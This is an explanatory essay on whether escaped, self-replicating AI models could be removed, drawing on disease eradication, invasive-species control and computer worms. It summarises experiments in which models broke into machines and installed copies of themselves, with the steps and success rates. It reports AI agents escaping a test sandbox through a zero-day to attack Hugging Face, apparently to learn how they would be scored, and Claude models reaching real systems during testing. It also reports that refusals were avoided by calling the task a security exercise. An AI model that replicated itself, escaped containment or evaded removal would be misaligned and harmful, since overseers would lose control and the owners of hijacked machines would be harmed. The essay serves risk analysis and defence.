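# Eradicating self-propagating threats: what botnets, worms, diseases and invasive species show about removing escaped AI

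## What eradication means and what it would mean for escaped AI

Eradication is the deliberate, permanent removal of something that copies itself. The word is used mainly in public health, where campaigns have eradicated one human disease, smallpox, and have spent decades trying to eradicate several others. Governments have also tried to eradicate insect pests and invasive animals, and police forces, software companies and volunteers have tried to remove programs that spread from computer to computer from the internet.

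AI researchers now ask whether AI systems could become another case. A trained AI model is a computer file, and files are easy to copy. In May 2026 researchers reported that models they had told to replicate copied themselves across deliberately vulnerable machines, an experiment covered in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. AI copies that ran and reproduced on machines outside the control of their developer and the authorities would form an escaped AI population. It is an open question whether people could remove such a population, and how completely. Older campaigns against diseases, pests and malicious software are the nearest thing to evidence.

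### The vocabulary of public health

For much of the twentieth century, epidemiologists used "eradication" in several senses. *The principles of disease elimination and eradication* (Dowdle, 1998) lists four: the extinction of the pathogen, the disappearance of a disease even where preventive measures have stopped, the end of transmission in a specified area, and a deliberate reduction of cases to zero worldwide, after which control measures can stop. A single country could eradicate a disease within its borders under the third definition but not under the fourth, which requires zero cases everywhere.

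In March 1997, the Dahlem Workshop on the Eradication of Infectious Diseases defined five terms for increasingly complete success against a disease. The terms distinguish an illness from the infection that causes it, one region from the whole world, and results that need continued work from results that don't. The definitions and disease examples below are Dowdle's, and beside each is a possible counterpart for AI copies.

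| Term | Meaning in public health | Example | Counterpart for escaped AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Deliberate reduction of a disease to a locally acceptable level; measures must continue | Diarrhoeal diseases | Copies still run, but defenders keep their number or their damage tolerable |
| Elimination of disease | Zero new cases of the illness in a defined area; measures must continue | Neonatal tetanus | Copies may still run, but do no damage in one country |
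| Elimination of infections | Zero new infections with the agent in a defined area; measures against its return must continue | Measles, poliomyelitis | No copies run in one country, but copies elsewhere can come back |
| Eradication | Permanent, worldwide reduction of new infections to zero; measures can stop | Smallpox | No copies run outside human control anywhere, and defenders can stand down |
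| Extinction | The agent exists neither in nature nor in any laboratory | None | Nobody holds the model's file any more, including its developer |

Writers on AI mostly use "control" to mean keeping a model under human direction, so "suppression" is a less confusing name for the lowest level, where defenders keep a population down without ever fully removing it.

The distinction between disease and infection matters for AI. The bacterium that causes tetanus lives in soil, and no campaign tries to remove it. Instead, vaccinating mothers and keeping deliveries clean protect newborns from the disease. Defenders might similarly stop escaped copies from doing damage, by securing the likely targets, long before they could remove the copies. This would help, but only for as long as the defences held, and copies that changed their methods could shorten that time.

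The difference between eradication and extinction matters just as much. Nobody has caught smallpox in nature since 1977, yet laboratories still hold the virus. The counterpart for AI is a stored model file that nobody is running. If only the developer has the file, it seems comparable to a virus sample in a guarded freezer. But many developers publish their models for anyone to download, and anyone with a copy can start a new outbreak by releasing the model again. Defenders who had removed every running copy of such a model would still need to keep up their defences, so they would not have achieved eradication in Dowdle's terms.

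His definition also concerns one specific agent, but an escape could involve several. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has suggested that a realistic worst case would be a swarm of different models on different types of hardware. Eradicating one model would leave the rest of the swarm in place, just as eradicating smallpox left measles.

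The workshop did not end the argument over words. A group at the conference that followed wanted to replace "elimination" with "regional eradication", according to the record published by the CDC, the US public health agency. Measures in a region could then stop once the risk of importing the disease had gone. Health agencies also speak of eliminating a disease "as a public health problem". The Carter Center, a charity that runs disease campaigns, describes this on its website as control to an arbitrarily defined level, which for leprosy means fewer than one case per 10,000 people. This usage could mislead if officials applied it to software, because a government could announce that it had eliminated a rogue AI as a security problem while thousands of copies were still running.

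### What an escaped copy is and what it needs

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human action. Worms commonly enter through a flaw in the target's software. The software's maker can issue a patch that corrects the flaw, but the patch has to reach each machine separately. A patch works somewhat like a vaccine, in that it protects a healthy machine but does not necessarily clean an infected one. A machine that is cleaned but not patched can catch the same worm again.

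A botnet is a network of hijacked machines that take instructions from an operator. The machines are often poorly secured household devices such as television boxes, appliances and security cameras. Their uses include sending spam, spreading malicious software and generating floods of bogus traffic, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Instructions arrive through a command channel, which may consist of servers, internet domain names or direct links between the infected machines. If defenders cut this channel, the operator loses control of the machines, but they stay infected. The same outbreak can be both a worm and a botnet, because "worm" describes how a program spreads and "botnet" describes how someone controls the infected machines.

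Unlike ordinary malicious software, an AI model has to carry its weights, the numbers that training has produced and that constitute the model. Weights are also called parameters. Running the model to produce output is called inference, and it takes memory and processing power in proportion to the model's size. Some leading commercial models may have more than 5 trillion parameters and need a data centre, while small models have a few billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Many small models are open-weight, which means that their developers publish the weights for download and do not control where anybody runs them.

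To survive and spread, an escaped copy needs a machine with enough memory, electric power, a network connection and a way to make the next copy. If the machine is hijacked, its owner unknowingly pays for the power and the connection. *RepliBench*, a set of self-replication tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests whether an AI system can obtain its weights, install itself on new computers, acquire money or computing power for further copies, and persist, which means keeping its access and staying out of human control for long periods. Each of these needs gives defenders a chance to intervene, for example by disconnecting the machine or patching the flaw that let the copy in.

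How much defenders can achieve with a single action depends on where the weights are. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a research post from Anthropic, describes an AI worm that carries its weights as it spreads, or downloads them again from a public site, and then runs inference on the machine it has broken into. No company provides the inference, so none can stop the copy by cutting off service. If the worm relies on downloads, the host site could remove the weights, but this would not affect copies that already have them.

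An agent (a model together with software that lets it act on a computer) can also run on a machine that doesn't hold the model's weights. In that case, only a small program spreads, carrying an access key, which is a secret string of characters that identifies a customer of an AI company. The program sends its requests to the company's data centre and acts on the answers. Even a million copies of the program would depend on the model in that data centre, and the company could cancel the key. A thief with stolen keys to several providers would lose little when one of them cancelled a key. Even so, there are a limited number of providers for defenders to work with, and they keep records of their traffic.

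Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, emphasised this dependence when he spoke to Sabin (2026) for *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. He argued that commercial models are a chokepoint and that attackers who turn to open models have to pay for computing power instead. Either way, he saw "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". His point about commercial models is persuasive, but the one about computing power is less so, because botnet operators steal the use of other people's machines. Zhou and Freeman tried this approach and got a small model to run, though very slowly, across a set of cheap television boxes. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the model that completed the whole copying sequence in their tests was far too large for such devices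 and ran on a separate server. An outbreak that worked this way would still have a centre that defenders could cut off.

### Whether one failure would be final

Some writers on AI risk, most famously Eliezer Yudkowsky, hold that humanity gets only one try at controlling advanced AI. They argue that engineers normally make things safe by learning from failures. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause, and the next aircraft is better. AI developers now work in much the same way. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* describes a cycle of testing a system, finding the failure, patching it and repeating. If a system became capable enough to overpower its makers, the first serious failure would leave them unable to repeat the cycle, and their experience with weaker systems might not have prepared them for that failure.

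Whether people could eradicate an escaped AI affects whether its escape would be a serious failure or the last failure. If they could remove it, they could study what went wrong and try again, as they do after other accidents. Otherwise, every later attempt to build AI safely would take place with the escaped AI still present.

Being able to remove escaped AI could reduce the long-term risk as much as making escapes far rarer. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI's risks can never fall to precisely zero, although he thinks the right choices can make them very small. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a serious escape is 1 percent each year. The chance of at least one escape in fifty years is then 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 percent. If nobody can reverse an escape, this is also the chance of a permanent one. If clean-up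 instead succeeds nine times in ten, the yearly chance of a permanent escape falls to 0.1 percent, and the chance over fifty years to about 5 percent. Developers would have to make escapes ten times rarer to get the same result by prevention alone.

The calculation assumes that the odds of a successful clean-up are the same for every escape, which is probably too optimistic. A more capable model would presumably be better at escaping and harder to remove, so the odds might be nine in ten for weak models but lower for the escape that mattered most. Removing a weak model would therefore be only limited evidence that a more capable one could be removed.

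A permanent escape is also not always a final failure in the sense of the one-try argument. Copies that people never fully removed, but that only sent spam, would be a lasting nuisance, and society lives with many of those. A system that seized decisive power within days would leave nobody to organise an eradication campaign. Eradication matters most between these extremes, when an escaped population is dangerous or becoming more so and people can still act against it.

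### The dispute of 2026

The UK AI Security Institute writes that the risks from self-replicating AI "may be especially difficult to reverse if they occur". It gives this as a reason for early detection and strong safeguards, but does not argue for the claim further. It says the harm could range from a minor annoyance to costly cyberattacks.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave a much more dramatic warning in September 2026, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July. It said that if a more capable swarm had similar faults, it might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", perhaps within six to twelve months. It put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. "Persistent" implies that defenders would struggle to remove the botnet, but the passage doesn't explain why they would. Sabin notes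 that the OpenAI agents were in a pre-release test with some of their safeguards switched off. To become a persistent botnet, a swarm like that would also need computing power that its developer could not withdraw.

Several security specialists objected at once. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify told Sabin that a single takeover is hard to picture because the internet consists of disparate networks and technologies, and that one should first ask what "take over" means in practice. This is a fair objection to Amodei's wording but a weaker one to the underlying worry, because a population of copies could be hard to remove without taking over the whole internet.

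On 12 October Anthropic published a post by Zhou and Freeman that added technical detail to the warning. They expect that small models may be able to replicate on cheap household devices within months, and that the result would be hard to shut down because there is "no centralized point to shut off". Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in remarks quoted by Geo News (2026) that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make" and that the post contained "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it reasonable to consider the scenario after the incidents of the preceding months, but would not treat it as a prediction. She said of its likelihood that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

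Martin and Ji, both responding to the October post, question how near or how likely an outbreak is but leave open what could be done about one. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, said in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* that a system spread over many devices might have no single place to shut it down. He and Anthropic are probably right about this for copies that carry their own weights. But smallpox had no single place to shut it down either, and health workers removed it over years, outbreak by outbreak, by finding the sick and vaccinating the people around them. Zhou and Freeman call their hypothetical replicator slow because its numbers would take days to double. If they doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would become about a thousand in a month.

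## What AI systems have shown of copying themselves

A population of AI copies can keep doubling only if each copy can make another that works. Each copy has to break into a suitable machine, move the model's weights there, get the model running and start the new copy on the same task. Researchers have tested AI systems on parts of this sequence since at least 2023, and by May 2026 they had tested the whole sequence. They told the systems to replicate, and in the harder tests they also supplied machines with known weaknesses. The results are therefore evidence of what AI systems can do in favourable conditions.

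### Early tests

In December 2024 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models could make working copies of themselves when told to. Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine, according to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*. The researchers gave each model software that let it run commands on a computer. When a file was missing or two programs conflicted, the models often worked around the problem, for instance by closing the other program or restarting the machine. In one version of the test, the model also had to program its copy to replicate in turn. By March 2025 the group had tested 32 AI systems and reported that 11 could replicate.

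The models in these experiments already had access to the place where the copy would go, so they did not have to break in. Their task was closer to installing software than to spreading like a worm.

RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's set of tests, covered more of the steps in self-replication but tested them separately. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues wrote its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, and concluded in 2025 that the leading models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. In 15 of the 20 families, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts. The models were good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating the websites of companies that rent it out. They were worse at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines afterwards.

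The institute (AISI) did not claim that a model able to do every component could also complete the whole sequence, because small chances of failure compound across steps. A model that succeeds at each of eight steps nine times in ten completes all eight only about 43 percent of the time (0.9^8).

### Break-in and copying in one run

An experiment in May 2026 combined hacking and self-replication in one test. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, describes an AI agent on one machine and a small web application on another, inside an isolated network. The application had one planted flaw, and the login details for the whole machine were stored where a successful intruder would find them. The agent had to break in, transfer the model, start it and check that it answered. A run counted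 as a success only if the new copy responded.

Open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their developers keep the weights on company servers, so the researchers had them install a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters instead. The paper's most striking result, a rise in success rate from 6 percent with Claude Opus 4 to 81 percent with Claude Opus 4.6, therefore measures how well a Claude model can install another company's model on a machine it has broken into.

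The table follows five of the models through the sequence. It leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Took control of the target | Transferred the weights | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
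| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

Some of these rates are lower when refusals are counted. Opus 4.6 refused in 4 of 40 runs, so its success rate over all runs was 72 percent. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124. But Air and colleagues found that they could often avoid refusals by describing the task as a security exercise, and anyone who has an open-weight model can remove its safety training altogether.

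Opus 4 took control of the target every time but failed to move the files in more than three-quarters of its runs. Opus 4.5 usually moved them but rarely got the installed model to respond. The gains across the three Claude models were therefore in transferring files and configuring software, which is routine work for systems administrators. Developers train their models to do this work for paying customers, so the ability to replicate will probably keep improving even if no developer wants it to.

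The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four servers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the first. It broke into the second server, installed itself there and passed on the instruction. Its copies then did the same to the third and fourth servers. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened until the researchers stopped it.

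One completed chain shows that this can happen, and a separate series with the larger Qwen model gives some idea of how often. The model succeeded in 19 percent of runs against the first target, its copies in 9 percent against the second, and the next copies in 6 percent against the third. The decline may be due to the targets rather than the copies, because each target had a different flaw while the weights were identical each time.

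Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets were easy. Each had a single simple flaw and no defensive software, and real websites rarely leave login details for the whole machine within reach. The agent also had the name of its target, and in the four-country chain the researchers had set up each server so that this name led to the next one. On the open internet, a copy would have to find its own targets with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable, vulnerable servers would probably be the main bottleneck, but they did not test this.

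Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" when speaking to The Guardian, as quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He thought that even a medium level of monitoring would make the outcome far less frightening, and that an intruder sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network each time it took over a machine would be very conspicuous. Air and colleagues reply in effect that such large transfers are routine where companies run AI models, and that their agents used several different methods to make them. O'Reilly seems right about ordinary office networks, but his objection is weaker for data centres full of GPUs, which are also where large models would most need to go.

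### A worm that finds its own targets

A month later, researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Cambridge tested a worm that had to look for its targets (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). They built an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, or simulated computers, including servers, workstations and household-type devices. In each of 15 runs, they released the worm from one machine, with no information about the others, and left it alone for seven days.

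On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained full control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4 of them, or about 62 percent of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. Individual break-in attempts often failed, but the worm had many copies running and could keep trying a difficult machine until one of them got in. A low success rate per attempt, like those of the Qwen models, would therefore slow a population's spread but not necessarily stop it.

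The worm used an unmodified open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU. Earlier studies had found models of this size too weak for such work. Guan and colleagues made up for this with software around the model that divided the attack into stages, recorded what had failed and supplied technical information when it was relevant.

An ordinary worm carries a fixed list of flaws to exploit, and people can stop it by patching those flaws. This worm worked out an attack for each machine. It exploited three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended, by reading the published warnings about them. Patching a flaw protects a machine less against such a worm than against older ones, because the machine may still have other flaws that the worm can find.

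Only some of the 20.4 machines held a complete AI model. The worm installed the model on machines with a GPU. On the others it installed only the agent program, which sent its requests to the machines that had the model. Defenders who found and disconnected all the machines with GPUs would therefore have disabled the rest as well. Guan and colleagues emphasise that if one GPU machine goes down, the agents switch to another, and that surviving copies can break back into machines that defenders have cleaned. Both points are valid, but the experiment tested neither, because nobody tried to remove the worm during the seven days.

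The network was also unusually easy to attack. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none ran software to detect or block the worm. In a real company, the vulnerable machines would be scattered among secure ones. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately gave the worm no way to hide or resist removal, which a criminal would presumably want to add. Several times, the worm rewrote its own code to get past security controls inside the test. The researchers had anticipated something like this and placed the barriers that kept the worm off the internet outside the virtual machines, where it could not reach them.

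### A large model that installed small ones

In their October 2026 post, Zhou and Freeman asked whether an AI worm could run on much cheaper hardware. In one test, a model had to set up another model on unfamiliar equipment, which is tedious because each type of chip needs different software. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, got inference running on eight of nine types of equipment, including Apple computers, small hobbyist boards and specialised data-centre chips. The model it installed was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news report on the study. The test therefore involved installing a model of similar size, and Qwen did not have to break into the machines or spread.

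Zhou and Freeman did test spreading. According to Tom's Hardware, they connected eight rented cloud machines that imitated Android devices and could each be entered without a password. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, directed an agent that moved from one machine to the next. The agent reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. None of the other open-weight models tested could complete the sequence without direction from GLM-5.2.

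However, GLM-5.2 installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device, rather than a copy of itself. Its own weights take up more than a terabyte, so it had to stay on a separate server. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that spread, had not done the work and probably could not have done it.

For true replication, a model that can do the work has to fit on the machines it captures. Zhou and Freeman project that models of up to 30 billion parameters will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. They get this date by extrapolating small models' past gains on a general index of AI capability, which assumes that skill at replication keeps pace with general capability. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have expected to start worrying around the summer of 2027.

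A small model has already replicated itself on better hardware. The Qwen model that crossed four countries has only 27 billion parameters, and it installed itself on each server. This is compatible with Zhou and Freeman's result, because the Qwen model moved between data-centre GPUs that work with the usual software for running AI models, while Zhou and Freeman's agents had to cope with machines that nobody had designed for the purpose. How soon small models can replicate therefore depends a good deal on which machines they have to copy themselves to.

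The speed differs even more. Each replication in the Palisade experiment took 30 to 60 minutes. Zhou and Freeman project a doubling time of days for cheap devices, but nobody has observed a population growing at that rate. The projected time is this long because a model runs slowly on such hardware. They estimate that the 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours just to set up inference on a television box.

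The 9-billion-parameter model at first succeeded in 45 percent of its attempts to set up inference. When each generation of copies left notes for the next about what had gone wrong, the rate rose to between 61 and 84 percent, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report. The model's weights stayed the same, so a population of identical copies could become better at spreading without further training.

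Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech who has studied worms since the early 2000s, objected to calling this self-replication. He told Engadget that "it's not full propagation," partly because Zhou and Freeman had run one of their models in pieces across many television boxes. He expects a real AI botnet to work more like a dropper, a small program that gets onto a machine and then installs other code or takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. He also pointed out that the break-in in their test was trivial. He thinks AI will mainly take over work that people now do, such as adapting malicious software to each new kind of chip.

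Bailey's objection is right about the GLM-5.2 test, but it does not apply to the Qwen models, which carried their own weights and started complete copies. The objection also matters for clean-up. If Bailey is right about the likely design, most infected machines would hold only a small program, and defenders could concentrate on the smaller number that held the model. Guan and colleagues' worm was already arranged this way.

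### Breakouts that nobody ordered

The models in these experiments replicated because researchers told them to. The evidence is mixed on whether a model would try it unprompted. Air and colleagues note that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as its measure of models' ability to replicate rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. They also cite a study by Zhang and colleagues (2025), in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a computer cluster and came under pressure in their work.

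This affects how often escapes are likely to happen, but matters much less to whether people could remove the copies afterwards. A criminal could give the instruction, and in the four-country chain each copy passed it on to the next, so after the first step no copy needed a tendency to replicate unprompted.

Models have, however, attacked real systems without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026. They reached the internet by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not patched. The agents then broke into Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated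 from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. None of the cases involved a zero-day, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner company had left the environment connected. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The package was ordinary code, so running it did not copy Claude to those systems.

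The agents that attacked Hugging Face also broke out without forming a self-sustaining population. They were part of an OpenAI test and presumably relied on models running on computers that OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could stop them by stopping the models, however far they had reached into other people's systems.

Even so, OpenAI was slow to notice. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI took until 20 July to establish that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. Containment was still possible after a week because the agents depended on OpenAI's models, whereas copies with their own weights could have spread during that time.

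## Growth, removal rate and size at discovery

How much a week's delay matters depends on how fast the copies multiply and how fast defenders remove them. Epidemiologists sum up this balance in the reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases each case produces. When R is 2, a hundred cases lead to two hundred and then four hundred, while at 0.8 they lead to eighty and then sixty-four, and the outbreak dies away. Defenders therefore have to keep R below 1 until no copies are left, but they don't have to prevent every new copy.

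### The condition for decline

R is highest when nobody is immune, and epidemiologists call this value R0. If vaccination makes a share p of the population immune and people mix at random, the same share of would-be infections fails, so R = R0 × (1 − p). R falls below 1 once p exceeds 1 − 1/R0. Smallpox has an R0 of roughly 5, which gives a threshold of 80 percent. The threshold for measles, with an R0 of roughly 15, is about 93 percent.

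The same arithmetic applies to patches. If each copy of a worm infected five other machines, the worm would start to die out once owners had patched more than 80 percent of the vulnerable machines. This assumes that a patch protects a machine completely. If the worm could switch to another flaw, as Guan and colleagues' worm could, patching 80 percent of machines would reduce R by less than 80 percent.

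Patches prevent new copies, but defenders can also remove existing ones. Suppose each copy produces new copies at a rate g per day, and defenders remove copies at a rate r per copy per day. A population that starts at N₀ has N₀ × e^((g − r)t) copies after t days, so it shrinks only if r is greater than g. A copy survives for 1/r days on average and makes g/r copies in that time, so R = g/r, and this is the same as the earlier condition that R be less than 1.

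Suppose there are 10,000 copies and they double every three days, consistent with Zhou and Freeman's projection of a doubling time of days for cheap household devices. The growth rate is ln 2 ÷ 3, or 0.231 a day. If defenders remove copies at 0.30 a day, the average copy survives a little over three days and R is 0.77. The population shrinks at the difference between the two rates, 0.069 a day, and takes ln(10,000) ÷ 0.069, or about 134 days, to fall to one copy.

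Defenders would have to find about a quarter of all copies every day for four and a half months. It takes so long because about three-quarters of the removals only offset growth. If defenders also patched half of the machines that the copies could move to, growth would halve, and the same removal effort would take about 50 days.

The figure of one copy is also an average. If copies multiply and disappear independently, there is roughly a 79 percent chance that none are left on day 134. In the remaining cases, about five are left on average, and any of them could restart the outbreak if defenders stopped removing copies.

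Now suppose that defenders cannot reach 200 of the copies (2 percent) or their descendants. This group keeps doubling every three days while the other 9,800 copies decline. The total falls to about 6,900 on the ninth day, returns to 10,000 by about the fifteenth and passes 200,000 within a month.

This is a harsh case, because it assumes that the refuge has room for unlimited growth. In a milder version, copies from the refuge spread everywhere and only 2 percent of all new copies land out of reach. The total then falls for four weeks, to about 4,200, and during that time the defenders' own count would look like that of a successful campaign. The total then grows again, returning to 10,000 after about three months and doubling every six weeks. Even if defenders removed every copy within reach the moment it appeared, the population would still double about every 150 days.

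### Six criteria from pest control

Ecologists have met the same condition in the field. Bomford and O'Brien (2020), in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, set out six criteria, which date from 1995 and which later work on invasive species treats as standard:

1. Removal exceeds the rate of increase at every population density.
2. No animals arrive from outside.
3. Every animal that can reproduce is at risk of removal.
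4. People can detect the animals at low density.
5. Eradication has a better ratio of benefits to costs than continuing control, after discounting.
6. Social and political conditions are suitable.

A campaign that fails any of the first three criteria cannot succeed. The last three determine whether eradication is better than controlling the pest indefinitely. Bomford and O'Brien concluded that few species or places meet all six, and that nobody had yet eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate from any continent.

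The first criterion is much stricter than it looks because it must hold "at every population density". Hunters take longer to find each animal as numbers fall. Once removal only matches growth, the population stops shrinking. In the worked example, if the removal rate dropped below 0.231 a day whenever fewer than 500 copies were left, the population would hover around 500 for as long as defenders kept working. The ecologist Graeme Caughley, whom Bomford and O'Brien quote, wrote that most attempts had become "unplanned and undesired exercises in sustained yield harvesting".

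Growth can also speed up as numbers fall. On Raoul Island, off New Zealand, hunters took 12 years to remove the feral goats. The vegetation recovered in the meantime, and with more food the surviving goats doubled their birth rate. Hunters then had to remove twice the proportion of goats just to keep the population falling, and the survivors had learned to avoid hunters and dogs.

Software can behave similarly. As the Slammer worm spread across the internet in January 2003, its copies competed for network capacity, so each later infection added less to the growth than an early one (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*). AI copies might also compete for graphics processors. If defenders removed half the copies, the rest would have more processors available and could multiply faster. Defenders should therefore plan for the growth rate of an uncrowded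 population, which may be higher than the one they observe.

Searching for software need not become less effective as copies become scarce. Hunters have to cover more ground to find each goat when few are left, but an automated scan that can recognise a copy finds the same share of copies whether there are a million or ten, although each copy found takes more scanning. This advantage lasts only as long as the scan can recognise the copies, and those that survive several scans are likely to be ones it can't recognise.

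A single aerial drop of poison bait can remove all the rodents from an island, according to Landcare Research, a New Zealand research institute. If they all die at once, it hardly matters how fast they breed. The closest equivalent for AI copies would be a switch-off or an update that reached every infected machine at the same time, and defenders would need access to all of those machines beforehand.

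Many campaigns also fail because they can't stop new individuals from arriving. California counted 27 successful eradications of insects, but 15 of them were of the same species, the oriental fruit fly, which kept coming back. Bomford and O'Brien doubt that anyone can eradicate feral cats where people keep cats as pets. Open-weight AI models pose a similar problem because many people run them lawfully, so defenders would have to tell escaped copies from legitimate ones, as they would feral cats from pets.

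The 2 percent refuge in the worked example violates the third criterion, that every breeding animal must be at risk. Animals often create such a refuge by their behaviour, for instance when some avoid traps and pass the tendency on. A campaign on Kapiti Island in New Zealand removed all the possums by combining traps, poison and trained dogs, so an animal that escaped one method was still exposed to another.

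Bomford and O'Brien's cost criterion may apply less well to escaped AI. Eradication is expensive now and its benefits come later, so it looks worse the more heavily planners discount the future. In Bomford and O'Brien's hypothetical example, eradication can pay for itself within 30 years without discounting, but not at a discount rate of 10 percent. This reasoning suits a pest that does about the same damage every year. If escaped AI copies became more dangerous over time, they would do more damage each year they remained, and eradication could be worth the expense even at a high discount rate.

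How far a species travels can matter more than how fast it breeds. Britain eradicated muskrats and coypus, two large rodents that breed quickly but don't spread far. It failed to eradicate mink, which breed much more slowly but travel further. AI copies resemble mink in this respect, and may travel even further. In the Palisade experiment, a model crossed four countries in under three hours, so defenders could not expect to contain an outbreak by working inwards from its edge.

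### Networks with a few very busy machines

The formula 1 − 1/R0 assumes that everyone has about the same number of contacts. In computer networks, the number of links per machine often varies far more. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), modelled an infection in networks where most machines have few links and a small number have a great many. The infection passes only between linked machines, and a recovered machine can catch it again. Their spreading rate is the rate at which the infection crosses one link, divided by the rate at which infected machines recover.

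In an evenly connected network, an infection dies out if its spreading rate is below a threshold. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that scale-free networks, which are extremely uneven, have no such threshold. An infection can persist in them however slowly it spreads, because it eventually reaches a hub (a machine with very many links), which infects many others and is soon reinfected by one of them.

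In models of this kind, the threshold is approximately the average number of links per machine divided by the average of the squared number of links. If 1,000 machines have four links each, the threshold is 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25. If 990 of them have three links each and the other ten have 103 each, the average is still four, but the average square rises from 16 to 115, so the threshold falls to about 0.035. Defenders would then have to clean machines about seven times as fast to end the same infection. They could instead secure the ten hubs, which would leave no unsecured machine with more than three links and raise the threshold to at least a third.

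*Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* finds that at low spreading rates an infection persists, but in only a tiny share of machines. It argues that this explains why many real computer viruses lingered for long periods without becoming common. A rare infection that never disappears still defeats an eradication campaign. *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* makes clear that the epidemic threshold reaches zero only in the limit of an infinitely large network, so in a real network it is low but not zero.

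Whether this applies to AI copies depends on how they find their targets. Slammer chose internet addresses at random, so any infected machine could reach almost any vulnerable one, regardless of how many links either had. A worm that spreads through email contacts or stolen passwords follows links, and some machines hold passwords for thousands of others. If AI copies spread this way, securing a few well-connected machines would help much more than securing the same number chosen at random.

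### Populations too small to survive

A campaign doesn't always have to remove the last individual. Animals in a very sparse population may fail to find mates, and the population then dies out unaided. Ecologists call this an Allee effect, in which individuals do worse as their numbers fall. Where the effect is strong, a population below a critical size shrinks by itself. Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012), in *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, cite evidence that gypsy moth patches in the United States cannot persist below a certain size. But they report unpublished data suggesting that strong Allee effects are rare in many groups of animals. Bomford and O'Brien warn that for some species a single fertile pair may be enough for recovery.

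A program that copies itself needs no mate, so it lacks the usual cause of an Allee effect. One complete copy on a suitable machine can start a new population.

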